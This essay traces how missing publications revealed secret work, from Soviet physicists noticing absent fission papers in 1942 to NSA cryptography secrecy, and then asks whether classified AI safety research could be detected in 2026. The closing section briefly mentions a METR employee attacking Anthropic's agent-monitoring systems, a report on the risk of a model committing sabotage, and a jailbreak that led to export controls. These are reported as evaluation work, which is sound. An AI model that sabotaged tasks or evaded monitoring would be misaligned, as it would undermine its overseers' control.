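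The date of the joint letter is uncertain. Shamberg puts it in the spring of 1942, which would rule out the GRU's August material as a cause and mean that Flerov and the notebook had more influence. The Academy's account implies late summer. A letter in August or September would explain why the decree came at the end of September, but a five-month delay after a spring letter would not have been strange while the government was trying to stop a German advance towards Stalingrad and the Caucasus.

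Ioffe's signature also shows how opinions had shifted. When Flerov spoke in Kazan in December 1941, Ioffe's response was reserved. By September he was supporting much the same proposal. Soviet physicists had learned almost nothing new about uranium in the meantime, and the country was still fighting for survival, but there was now evidence that other countries were working on a bomb, and a senior official wanted Ioffe's support.

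Kaftanov remembered that several departments, including the state planning agency, opposed the plan when the State Defence Committee discussed it. In his account, Stalin paced his office for a while and then said that it had to be done. No other witness seems to have described this scene, so the decree itself is a safer source.

The order, number 2352, told the Academy to resume research into whether atomic energy could be used, and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Stalin had not yet decided to build a bomb. According to the text in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the Academy was also to organise a special nuclear laboratory, have equipment for separating uranium-235 by 1 January and produce enough of the isotope for experiments by 1 March. A factory in Kazan was to build a centrifuge designed by Fritz Lange, a physicist who had worked on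 isotope separation in Kharkov before the war.

Most sources date the decree 28 September, but *Sobolev of the Euler School* (Kutateladze, 2008) gives the 24th. Someone wrote the day and number by hand on the typed text, which may explain the confusion. A government progress report from the following February refers to the decree of 28 September, so the later date is more reliable. Kutateladze also says that Stalin did not sign the original, because he usually signed the cover of a folder of documents instead.

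The full text went to five people, including Molotov (Stalin's deputy on the committee), Kaftanov and Ioffe. Beria was not on the list, which suggests that the decree came from Kaftanov and the scientists rather than from Beria's intelligence service. It does not prove this, because Beria sat on the committee and could have learned of the order there. Khlopin was not consulted, and a note he wrote in January 1943 hints that he was annoyed about it.

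### What espionage and silence could each supply

Neither source would have been enough for a government deciding how much to spend. Only the spies could supply figures for the uranium a bomb needed and methods of separating it. Igor Kurchatov, whom Ioffe recommended to lead the work, first saw the intelligence, including the MAUD report, in October or November 1942. Holloway says that Kurchatov judged the report to be the work of very good physicists and found a bomb much more feasible than his colleagues had thought. In late March 1943 he learned about plutonium from further intelligence and added it to the Soviet programme. Seaborg and his colleagues had let the *Physical Review* withhold that discovery, so withholding it delayed Kurchatov by about two years at most.

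Beria worried that the people passing on intelligence reports might be working for the British, and more reports from the same agents could not settle the question. The journals were a separate source of evidence. To fake the disappearance of fission papers, British intelligence would have had to persuade physicists in another country to stop publishing for months, in the hope that somebody in Moscow would notice.

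Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thought the British reports were equally likely to be genuine or planted. If the American papers were 80 per cent likely to be missing if there was a real project, and 40 per cent likely to be missing if there was not, because of the war, their absence would raise the probability that the reports were genuine from one half to two thirds. This is modest evidence, but Beria's agents could not have contaminated it.

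As a physicist, Flerov could also judge whether the reports made sense, whereas Beria's officers could copy a British figure for the critical mass without knowing whether it was plausible. Flerov had come to believe that a fast-neutron bomb could work before he knew of any British report, so his opinion carried some weight even though he was only a lieutenant.

No known document shows that Stalin or Beria compared the disappearance of fission papers with the intelligence in this way. Kaftanov is the only official who clearly knew of both, and he left no record from 1942 of how he weighed them. The GRU also had both kinds of evidence, since Khlopin's reply mentioned the missing papers. It later sent its material to Kaftanov, but it is unknown whether Khlopin's remark influenced that decision.

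### Did the letter start the programme?

For decades, Soviet books said that Flerov's letter to Stalin had prompted work on the bomb. Builo writes that this was the official view, even in academic works, along with the claim that Soviet scientists had created the bomb entirely on their own. This account suited the Soviet government because it left out the spies.

After the Soviet collapse, former intelligence officers claimed much more of the credit. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, described the argument in 1996 as a "bitter dispute" between the two groups, and thought national pride was also involved. If the spies had done the important work, Russia looked like a country that could only catch up with the West by copying it. Each side therefore had reasons, mostly unrelated to what happened in 1942, to exaggerate or belittle the letter.

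Shamberg, among others, gives the letter little weight. He writes that it "did not play a decisive role" and was added to the many reports from agents. He may well be right about the letter to Stalin, since there is no evidence that Stalin read it. But he doesn't address the account of Kaftanov, who helped to propose the decree and said that Flerov had influenced him. Kaftanov had no obvious reason to invent this, although by 1985 Flerov was a famous academician, and having listened to him would have reflected well on Kaftanov.

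Earlier appeals had failed, which also counts against the idea that one letter could have started the Soviet atomic project. In July 1940 Khlopin and two other academicians told a deputy head of the government that Britain, the United States and Germany were working "feverishly" on atomic energy and spending huge sums. They were greatly exaggerating, at least about the Americans, and their appeal led only to the Uranium Commission. Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel's proposal for a bomb made no progress in 1940 and 1941. Sixty years later, in *Remarks on the paper by G A Goncharov and L D Ryabev* (2002), Shpinel still argued that work could have begun two years sooner if officials had listened. Flerov had better arguments, but he was also luckier, because his letter reached an official who was about to receive other evidence for the same conclusion.

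Some people have suggested that intelligence officers arranged Flerov's letter so that a physicist would vouch for what their agents had found. The origin of this claim is obscure, but it may have come from the GRU's approach to the Academy, or from Kvasnikov's story that he too had noticed the missing papers. An officer did help Flerov travel to Kazan in December 1941, but that officer belonged to the air force academy where Flerov was a cadet.

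The known documents do not support the claim, and the order of events makes it unlikely. Flerov was arguing for a bomb by late 1941, and his surviving letters and drafts read as if nobody was answering him. In May 1942 the GRU asked the Academy whether a bomb was possible and got a discouraging reply. It would have had little reason to ask if it had already recruited a physicist who believed in the bomb. The Academy's history treats the letters and the intelligence as separate influences. But many Soviet intelligence files remain closed, so a contact missing from the published record can't be ruled out.

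The evidence suggests that Flerov's campaign was one of several prompts for the decree, and that his letter to Kaftanov mattered more than the famous one to Stalin. The government would probably have acted before long even without him, because the GRU's material reached Kaftanov in August and Beria's memorandum reached Stalin in October. Flerov may have brought the decree forward by weeks or months, and he helped make Kaftanov willing to believe the other evidence.

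### A small laboratory

The decree changed less in practice than its deadlines suggest. The Wilson Center's *Report of Secretariat of Council of People’s Commissars of USSR* (1943), sent to Molotov in February, describes a laboratory in Kazan under Kurchatov and delays in nearly everything else. Lange's centrifuge design had arrived in mid-December instead of October. The other separation equipment existed only on paper, so nobody had produced any uranium-235. The Academy had not received the metals and two lathes it was entitled to because it had never sent in the order forms.

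On 11 February 1943 the State Defence Committee put Kurchatov in charge of the science, and Kaftanov and Mikhail Pervukhin, the minister responsible for power stations, in charge of day-to-day management. The laboratory moved to Moscow and became known as Laboratory No. 2. Dyakov and Gurevich reproduce an order dated August 1943 that lists the laboratory's first eleven scientists, including Flerov. According to Shamberg, it had 74 employees by the end of April 1944, only 25 of them scientists.

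Kurchatov and a colleague admitted in a report of August 1945, which Kutateladze quotes, that at first the laboratory had no premises, equipment, staff or uranium of its own. For its first year or more, the programme Flerov had called for consisted mainly of physicists studying secret material that spies had obtained abroad and checking it by calculation and a few experiments.

Kurchatov was unhappy with this pace. In a letter to Beria dated 29 September 1944 (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*), he wrote that scientists and engineers abroad were working on uranium on a scale never seen before, while the situation at home was "completely unsatisfactory". He now knew far more about the American project than Flerov had known in 1942, but he still could not get the resources he wanted. Beria took over the project that December and it began to move faster, but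 Holloway estimates that at most about a thousand people were working on it in early 1945. In May, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more for the laboratory.

Stalin made the bomb a crash programme after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later he created a special committee under Beria and a directorate to build and run the factories. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" and not to worry about the cost. Holloway cites official figures showing that more than 600,000 people were involved by 1951, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany.

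Uranium supply had been a serious obstacle, and in August 1945 the government did not know where it would find enough ore. Part of the supply came from Germany, where Yuli Khariton and another physicist found a hundred tons of uranium oxide after the German surrender. Kurchatov thought this had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Builo says that the American bomb drawings obtained by Soviet agents saved up to two years more.

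The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, more than seven years after Flerov's letter to Stalin. Just over three of those years passed before Hiroshima, and in that time the government had a correct warning, detailed intelligence and a laboratory with a few dozen scientists. Producing the bomb took another four years, with almost unlimited money and labour. The Soviet government did not announce the test, but American scientists detected it and President Truman announced it about three weeks later.

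## How a secret-keeper can make silence less revealing

Breit's committee judged each fission paper by what its publication would reveal, but Flerov and Khlopin learned something from the absence of such papers. A government with a secret therefore has to consider how rivals will interpret a gap in publication as well as how they could use the missing result. It can make gaps harder to interpret, but usually only by withholding harmless research or by accepting suspicions it cannot answer.

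### Disclosure theory

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where a seller knows more about his goods than buyers do. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that such a seller cannot hide what he knows by staying silent if buyers know he has the information, revealing it costs him nothing and he cannot lie about it. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets out the argument, which starts with the seller who has the best news and works down.

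Suppose ten sellers have goods of quality 1 to 10, one at each level, and buyers pay each silent seller the average quality of all the silent sellers' goods. If everyone stays silent, the average is 5.5, so the sellers at 6 to 10 gain by proving their quality. The average for the rest is then 3, so the sellers at 4 and 5 prove theirs. The average drops to 2, so the seller at 3 does the same, and then the seller at 2. Only the seller at 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer from his silence that his goods are the worst. Economists call this unravelling.

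Real firms still often keep quiet. One explanation, from Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), is that a manager may have no information to disclose, and investors can't tell whether he has any. Suppose half the sellers in the example don't know the quality of their own goods. A seller who knows his are a 4 can now pass for one who doesn't know. Sellers at 1 to 4 stay silent, those at 5 or above disclose, and buyers pay a silent seller about 4.6. Silence is still mildly bad news, but it is ambiguous. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case, in which a seller's quality test is sometimes inconclusive. He announces a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one, and buyers can't distinguish a bad result from an inconclusive one.

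When a government hides a discovery, its silence suggests important news rather than bad news. The government wants its rivals to believe that its scientists have found nothing that matters. It can safely publish harmless results, and each one removes a reason for suspicion. That leaves only the sensitive results unpublished, so a rival who knows that the scientists had results will infer from a gap that they found something important. This unravelling may stop partway, though, because the government cannot prove that a result is only moderately important without revealing it.

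Dye's explanation applies too, since scientists often have nothing to publish. An experiment fails, or a scientist leaves to work on radar, and journals don't announce it. These ordinary silences help a secret-keeper by making any one silence less revealing.

Schaefer (2022) added leaks to Dye's model and found that as leaks become more likely, managers find it harder to hide information, but investors also think better of a firm when nothing has leaked. Similarly, a government whose rival has good spies gains some credibility if the spies find nothing. Britain lost that advantage when Soviet agents obtained the MAUD report.

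Real readers may also draw weaker conclusions from silence than the theory predicts. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News*, tested the theory in laboratory experiments and found that people were not sceptical enough about what others left undisclosed. Otto Hahn similarly noticed that American papers were missing but made nothing of it. A government would still be unwise to rely on such readers, because a single reader who understands the silence can alert his own government by letter, as Flerov did.

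### A hundred papers

Suppose a field yields 100 papers a year, five of them important, and a rival can tell when a paper is missing, perhaps because its author had announced the experiment. If the government withholds only the five important papers, every gap marks an important result. If it withholds 50, including those five, one gap in ten does. If it withholds all 100, one gap in twenty does, which is what the rival would have guessed without looking. He then learns nothing about which papers are important, but the government has suppressed 95 harmless ones.

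| Papers withheld | Harmless papers lost | Chance that a gap hides an important result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100% | unlimited |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 19 |
| 20 | 15 | 25% | 6.3 |
| 50 | 45 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 100 | 95 | 5% | 1 |

The first few harmless papers provide most of the disguise. If five important papers are missing, withholding five harmless ones halves the chance that a given gap matters. Once 45 harmless papers are missing, withholding another fifty lowers that chance only from 10 per cent to 5. A government that only wants to stop a rival from picking out the important results therefore does not need blanket secrecy. But the harmless papers have to resemble the important ones. If 45 of the missing papers would obviously have been about the chemistry of fission fragments and five about neutrons in carbon, the rival will ignore the 45.

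Blanket secrecy hides which papers matter, but it can still reveal an interest in the field, because a field with no papers stands out from its neighbours. Flerov did not need to know which fission paper mattered to suspect secret work. To hide its interest in the whole subject, a government would have to withhold papers in other subjects as well. If it did this across twenty fields that each produced 100 papers a year, it would withhold 1,995 harmless papers a year to protect five.

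### An early blanket rule

A government can weaken the signal by imposing secrecy before there is a discovery to hide. If a ministry closes a field in January and its scientists make their discovery in June, a reader sees no change in June. If the ministry waits for the discovery, a reader can date it from the start of the silence. But an early rule blocks every harmless paper in the field from the first day, and the ministry has to choose the field before it knows where the discovery will come. A rival may also wonder why it chose that field.

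The Soviet Union largely avoided that last problem after the war by restricting nearly everything. In June 1947 a government resolution made research in all areas of science a state secret until it was finished and officials had approved publication. The rule covered even classical philology and Buddhist studies, according to Bukharin and Karpyuk's *Academic Science and Secrecy in the Late Stalin Period* (2020). The government said it was worried that journals were helping foreign intelligence, and it doesn't seem to have intended the rule to disguise secret work. Still, a foreign reader could hardly have concluded from one missing Soviet paper that its author was working on a bomb.

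Sergei Vavilov, the physicist who headed the Academy of Sciences, wrote to Stalin in 1948 about the harm secrecy was doing, and drafted another letter on the subject. About twenty papers on cosmic rays were waiting for a decision, and he saw no state secrets in them. Physicists abroad were making the same discoveries within months, so delay meant losing the credit. Even experienced researchers made mistakes, and secrecy kept their colleagues from catching them.

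Vavilov read foreign journals much as Flerov had. He told Stalin that physicists in the United States, Britain, France and Italy were publishing many important results on cosmic rays immediately, but that most work on how the rays split uranium and thorium was undoubtedly being kept out of print. Flerov never mentioned comparing neighbouring subjects in this way. Vavilov guessed that committees of experts had been screening papers, and he recommended that the Soviet Union set up such a committee, although his own comparison had shown how easily a foreign physicist could see what partial secrecy was protecting.

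### Cutting back slowly

A censor can also reduce publication gradually, so that each year's fall looks like chance. A field that averages 100 papers a year will normally vary by about ten, so a drop to 90 would surprise nobody. But after five such drops only 50 are left, and a reader who compares that with the original 100 will not attribute the fall to chance. Gradual reduction works best against readers who don't remember how many papers used to appear or don't have all the back issues to check.

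If the censor reduces the number of papers gradually by removing them at random, important results also go on appearing for years. If he removes the important ones first, the total falls slowly, but a specialist can see which questions are no longer being addressed. Something like this happened by accident in the *Physical Review*, where the number of fission papers declined only moderately from 1940 to 1941 while the crucial measurements disappeared.

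Bukharin and Karpyuk describe another gradual disappearance, in a Soviet mathematics journal. In 1946 it still printed long summaries for foreign readers, some of several pages. During 1947 some articles lacked them, and in the first issue of 1948 articles received early in 1947 had none. The change was obvious to a reader who compared the 1946 and 1948 volumes, though anyone reading issue by issue might have blamed a careless editor.

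### Harmless papers and decoys

If scientists on a secret project keep publishing harmless work, a rival cannot learn much by looking for missing names. This takes some of their time away from the project, unless they have old results to write up. Fermi's name was still on fission papers in 1941, for example. The method fails against a reader who pays attention to content, as Peierls did when he noticed that Heisenberg had given a formal lecture with nothing new in it.

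A bolder censor could print false results. No known evidence shows that the Allies ever published decoy fission papers. The letters from the *Physical Review*'s files that APS News printed concern real papers held back during the war and contain no mention of false ones. This does not rule out decoys, because files on a deception might have stayed secret longer than files on ordinary censorship.

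There are good reasons to doubt that anyone tried to publish a decoy. The obvious choice would have been a false figure for how many neutrons carbon absorbs, but any laboratory with pure graphite could have tested it. American physicists outside the secret might also have relied on it, and an editor who knew the truth would have risked his journal's reputation. German physicists arrived at a misleading figure on their own. The closest thing to a decoy that the Allies are known to have used was a few words in a list for newspapers.

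### The press request of June 1943

Newspapers had written freely about atomic power before the war, and the scientists' silence did not cover them. On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, asked American editors not to mention "atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission, atomic splitting" (quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship*). According to the New York Review of Science Fiction (2017), the confidential note went to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every US radio station. It also covered military uses of heavy water and cyclotrons, and nine elements or isotopes: polonium, uranium, ytterbium, hafnium, protactinium, radium, rhenium, thorium and deuterium.

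Some of these were decoys. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information* quotes General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, as writing that decoy words such as "yttrium" camouflaged the list's purpose. The version above has ytterbium, a different element with a similar name, so either Groves or a copyist probably confused the two. Hafnium and rhenium also look like decoys. The decoys could hide only which materials mattered, because the note named atomic fission outright.

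The request therefore worked against one purpose of the secrecy. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* lists keeping the Axis ignorant of Allied interest in atomic weapons among the aims of the project's security system. Flerov had needed two libraries and years of training to suspect this interest, but a German agent could have learned of it from a single editor who talked about the request. Groves and Price presumably thought the risk worth taking because a detailed newspaper story could have done more harm.

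The censorship did not produce complete silence. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out on his blog, Restricted Data, that it was voluntary, with no fines or threats behind it, and that there were many leaks. According to the History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*, he believes the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an open secret in Washington.

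In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about a uranium-235 bomb, and investigators came to ask where he had got the idea. According to the fan magazine Scientifictionist (1946), the editor of *Astounding*, John W. Campbell, talked the Army out of banning such stories by arguing that their disappearance would give Germany and Japan a "deadly tip-off". But Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*, writes that the FBI told Campbell to stop talking about atomic bombs. The fan magazine's version flatters Campbell and may well come from him.

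The argument attributed to Campbell was sound, whoever won. *Astounding* had been printing stories about atomic power and weapons since at least 1940, so its readers could have noticed if they stopped. Campbell himself had noticed a similar silence, remarking in a July 1941 article for another magazine that American scientists no longer talked about fission. Wellerstein says that many publications made the same point at the time, so a Soviet reader of the American popular press could have found Flerov's clue without reading physics journals.

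The Office of Censorship was more relaxed before the invasion of France in 1944. Everyone expected an invasion, and newspapers speculated constantly about where and when it would come. The Office let them continue because a ban might have helped Germany guess the date.

### The warning to cryptographers

In 1943 the government identified the subject to keep it out of the news. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, tried to avoid identifying the research it worried about, which left it with little control over that research. Martin Hellman of Stanford wanted to publish on cryptography, the design of codes and ciphers, without causing the agency trouble, but its staff would not tell him which areas to avoid (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Such a list would have pointed to the agency's secrets. Without one, Hellman and his student Whitfield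 Diffie published a technique in 1976 that the NSA regarded as classified.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium with papers by Hellman's group. Meyer warned that publishing on cryptography might break the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but reporters for *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director denied that it had tried to suppress research, and Wallerstein notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) that a Senate committee found Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative.

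A foreign reader could learn from the letter without settling that question. It specified the journal issues that contained Hellman's articles, and press coverage spread the news that someone inside the NSA considered such work dangerous. Despite the warning, Hellman presented his students' papers, on legal advice, while they stood beside him on the stage, and nobody was prosecuted.

Secrecy orders on inventions were just as conspicuous, and especially revealing because each pointed to a single invention. Wallerstein describes how the Patent Office forbade George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee to disclose an encryption device, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It also imposed an order on three Seattle engineers who had designed a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused widely reported protests, and the government lifted them in 1978.

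Under the voluntary system that followed, the NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and judged only two to have implications for national security. The field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. It was therefore close in size to the invented field of 100 papers, with roughly the same share of sensitive ones. The agency and the authors settled both cases by agreement. If the NSA had simply suppressed the two papers, the authors' colleagues would probably have noticed.

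The system lasted about ten years. Admiral Bobby Inman, who was the NSA's director when the system began, recalled that it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. The agency had feared all along that a "blockbuster" paper would get past the system.

Denying funding is less noticeable than stopping publication. If an agency rejects a grant proposal, the paper is never written, and outsiders have no reason to expect it or notice its absence. The NSA reviewed cryptography proposals sent to the National Science Foundation, which paid for much academic research. Corrigan-Gibbs writes that the NSA appears to have used these reviews to exert some control over the field, though funders often don't have to explain rejections and the effect is hard to measure.

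This method also depends on recognising important work in advance. With a grant that the NSA had approved, Ron Rivest helped develop RSA, which became one of the most widely used encryption systems in the world. According to an internal history, his proposal was too general for the agency to spot the threat. The NSA later offered to fund research by Rivest's colleague Leonard Adleman directly. Adleman protested because he feared that his results would be classified, and the Foundation funded him instead.

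### The design rules of DES

IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher, around 1974, and the U.S. government adopted it for civilian use in 1977. The government published the complete algorithm in its official journal, the *Federal Register*, but the reasons for the design stayed secret. Many outsiders suspected that the NSA, which had advised IBM, was hiding a "trap door", a weakness that would let it read other people's messages. Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the silence had concealed a protection against an attack that nobody had published at the time.

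The attack, differential cryptanalysis, uses pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. Each round combines part of the message with part of the key, then feeds the result through eight small tables called S-boxes. The attacker does not know the key, but it affects both messages in the same way, so it cancels out of the difference between them as they enter a table. Some differences going into a table are more likely than others to produce a particular difference coming out. By following the likely differences from round to round across an enormous number of pairs, the attacker can work out the key.

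IBM's team had chosen the tables to make this attack as hard as possible. Under one secret rule, a given difference between two inputs to a table could produce the same difference between the outputs for at most eight of the 32 possible pairs, a chance of one in four. Other rules forced an attacker to get past an average of at least 1.6 tables per round, or about nineteen over twelve rounds. The chance of getting past all of them is at most about (1/4)¹⁹, or one in 275 billion. Coppersmith explains that the team discussed the matter with the NSA and kept the rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers.

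In Dye's terms, the silence had two possible explanations, and most critics picked the wrong one. Their suspicion may have helped to protect the secret, since people looking for a hidden weakness were less likely to think of a hidden strength. But the published tables still contained the evidence, and outsiders had worked out several of the rules before Coppersmith confirmed them. Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, began investigating the attack in 1988 and published it soon afterwards. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) reports that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker, a strong hint that its designers had known what they were doing.

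The secrecy harmed people who had nothing to do with espionage. Bank customers and businesses relied on a standard that many experts distrusted, partly because they feared a danger that did not exist. Designers of later civilian ciphers, such as the Japanese FEAL, didn't know their ciphers needed the protection, and the attack worked against several of these ciphers.

The critics were also partly right about the NSA. Declassified documents that Corrigan-Gibbs cites show that the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two settled on 56. An attacker then had only 1/256 as many keys to try as with 64 bits. In 1979 Inman had publicly said it was "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it. His denial may have calmed some critics at the time, but the documents made it look misleading at best.

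An official can make silence less revealing by refusing to confirm or deny anything. He has to refuse even when he has nothing to hide, because if he usually answers "no" and one day declines to comment, listeners will take that as a "yes". This means he can't reassure people even when the truth is reassuring. Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known about. He wouldn't tell them, though he repeated that he thought the cipher was still viable. They couldn't tell whether he was hiding a stronger attack or would have refused anyway.

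## Whether outsiders would notice that AI safety research had been classified

An outsider in late 2026 would need to know what AI safety research to expect before they could spot a gap in it, as Flerov did in physics. Whether outsiders would notice that a government had classified the research depends mostly on how much it classified. A ban on the whole field would be obvious within days, because researchers would talk about it before their papers stopped. An order covering one topic at one company could easily go unnoticed, since companies already withhold a lot of research for commercial reasons and much of their work concerns models that outsiders have never seen.

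### What appears in the open

AI safety has no equivalent of the *Physical Review*, a single journal where a reader could find much of the world's work. University researchers usually post their papers online as preprints, before a journal or conference has reviewed them. The leading companies post preprints too, but they publish much of their safety work on their own websites. With most new models they also release a system card, a report on what the model can do and how they tested it for dangerous behaviour.

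Outside evaluators also publish. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR lists four publications between 17 February and 8 May 2026, including a review of the AI company Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, and an account of the three weeks a METR employee spent attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. That is roughly one every four weeks. If publications appeared at random at that rate, two months of silence would happen about one time in ten and should not cause concern, while six months would happen about one time in a thousand.

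Missing publications are easier to spot when they follow a timetable. Anthropic issued risk reports in February and August 2026, and METR reviewed the section on automated research in both. Regular readers will expect another report and review in early 2027. Governments and companies have also promised documents in advance. According to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the world's most capable models before their release, will publish details of new technical standards before a G20 meeting in Miami.

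*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed in the United States on 29 September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Outsiders would notice a missed deadline more easily than a missing paper, although the auditors may publish little of what they find.

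Journalists do notice missing evaluations. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. This was news because such tests had become routine. But a company might skip a test because it is in a hurry, dislikes the terms or has something to hide, and outsiders can't tell which from the missing test alone.

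Names missing from journals would probably be less informative than they were in 1942, because researchers who join a company often publish less. One person's absence would therefore mean little. But if a dozen specialists in one topic all moved to a government laboratory and stopped publishing, their former colleagues would know.

Outsiders would find it hardest to notice missing research on models they don't know about. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a model can already be helping Anthropic's staff with research while the public record ends with the previous generation. In 1940 the open questions about uranium were the same for everybody, but a reader in 2026 cannot expect a paper on the strange behaviour of a model he has never heard of, so he won't notice if none appears.

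### What the law restricts now

No American or British law or published order appears to classify the whole field of AI safety research. American policy relies on the companies' promises. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that after the September agreement the United States will stick to self-regulation, with independent audits and internal controls.

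Some testing of AI models for nuclear risks is already secret. Testers need to know what a correct answer looks like to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and American law classifies information on weapon design no matter who produces it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American arsenal, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a top-secret setting in 2024. Anthropic has publicly acknowledged the tests. Outsiders have little reason to infer a breakthrough from the missing details, because the rule is decades older than the models and the reason for it is well known.

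Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories probably do other AI safety work in secret. Because that work was never published, outsiders cannot detect it by a drop in publications.

In June 2026, Anthropic shut off access to two newly released AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Trump administration put export controls on them, according to Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt. Customers knew at once. Within three days, Masnick wrote that a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, had triggered the controls, and that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had told the government about it. The controls applied to the models and did not stop anyone from publishing safety research, but they show that Washington is willing to use security law against an AI company at short notice, and that a restriction on a product in daily use cannot stay secret.

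### Commercial secrecy as noise

Readers who notice missing papers in 2026 can attribute them to competition between companies, just as readers in 1942 could attribute them to the war. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and was holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. A safety paper that reveals how a new model works could be delayed under such a rule too.

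Companies have also been disclosing less about their models in general. The average company score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though changes to the questions may explain some of the fall. People who are used to companies disclosing less each year won't read much into one more omission.

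Redactions in outside evaluations are common, and many are mundane. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. None of the removed material affected the conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 report, found no redactions that needed comment. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that readers could see only in summary.

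This background would make a security order hard to recognise. A company could say it was publishing less to avoid helping other developers, and it could give the same explanation whether its own managers or an intelligence agency had asked for the cut. Outsiders would also be unable to distinguish small cuts from ordinary year-to-year variation.

Safety research outside the companies would also make classification harder to notice. If the government classified only the companies' research, universities and nonprofits would keep publishing and the field would still look busy. But they mostly study models that the public can use, which are often older than the ones inside the companies. The order would therefore remove the newest work, and outsiders might mistake its absence for the usual delay.

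California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 makes some omissions easier to interpret. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or national security, among other reasons, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows. If a company that had always cited trade secrets began citing national security, a careful reader might suspect that some of its research had been classified.

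### Why a gap could also show sooner

Unlike the journals Flerov searched, preprints appear every working day, and anyone can read them online, including rival companies and foreign governments. If a research group that had posted a paper every few weeks stopped, a competitor could notice within months.

Some readers also follow particular figures from one report to the next. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, tracks how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than they used to. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he compares one system card's estimate of about 1.7 times the earlier rate with a new estimate of about 1.9, which includes results from unreleased models. If Anthropic's next system card left the figure out, people like him would probably notice the same day.

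AI could do much of this watching, which Flerov did from memory for one field. A language model can read thousands of abstracts, list the questions researchers said they would take up next, and check which remain unanswered. It can also find researchers who have stopped publishing and look up where they work now.

Searching everywhere produces false alarms, however. Suppose a government uses its models to monitor 500 topics, and each has a 1 per cent chance in a given quarter of a drop in publications for ordinary reasons. The government will get about five false alarms a quarter. If another country has just classified one more topic, there will be about six alarms, only one of them real. The search would still be useful, because six topics are few enough for a human specialist or a spy to investigate.

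A government that wanted to classify the whole field would also have to tell the people in it. Szilard had trouble keeping a few dozen physicists quiet, although most of them shared his fear of Germany. AI safety researchers work in many countries for competing employers, and quite a few of them think the public should know more about the risks, so somebody would surely reveal that the research had been classified.

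### The METR redactions

The most closely watched omission of 2026 was evidence about how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic let METR interview its researchers and examine internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including test scores and training records of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

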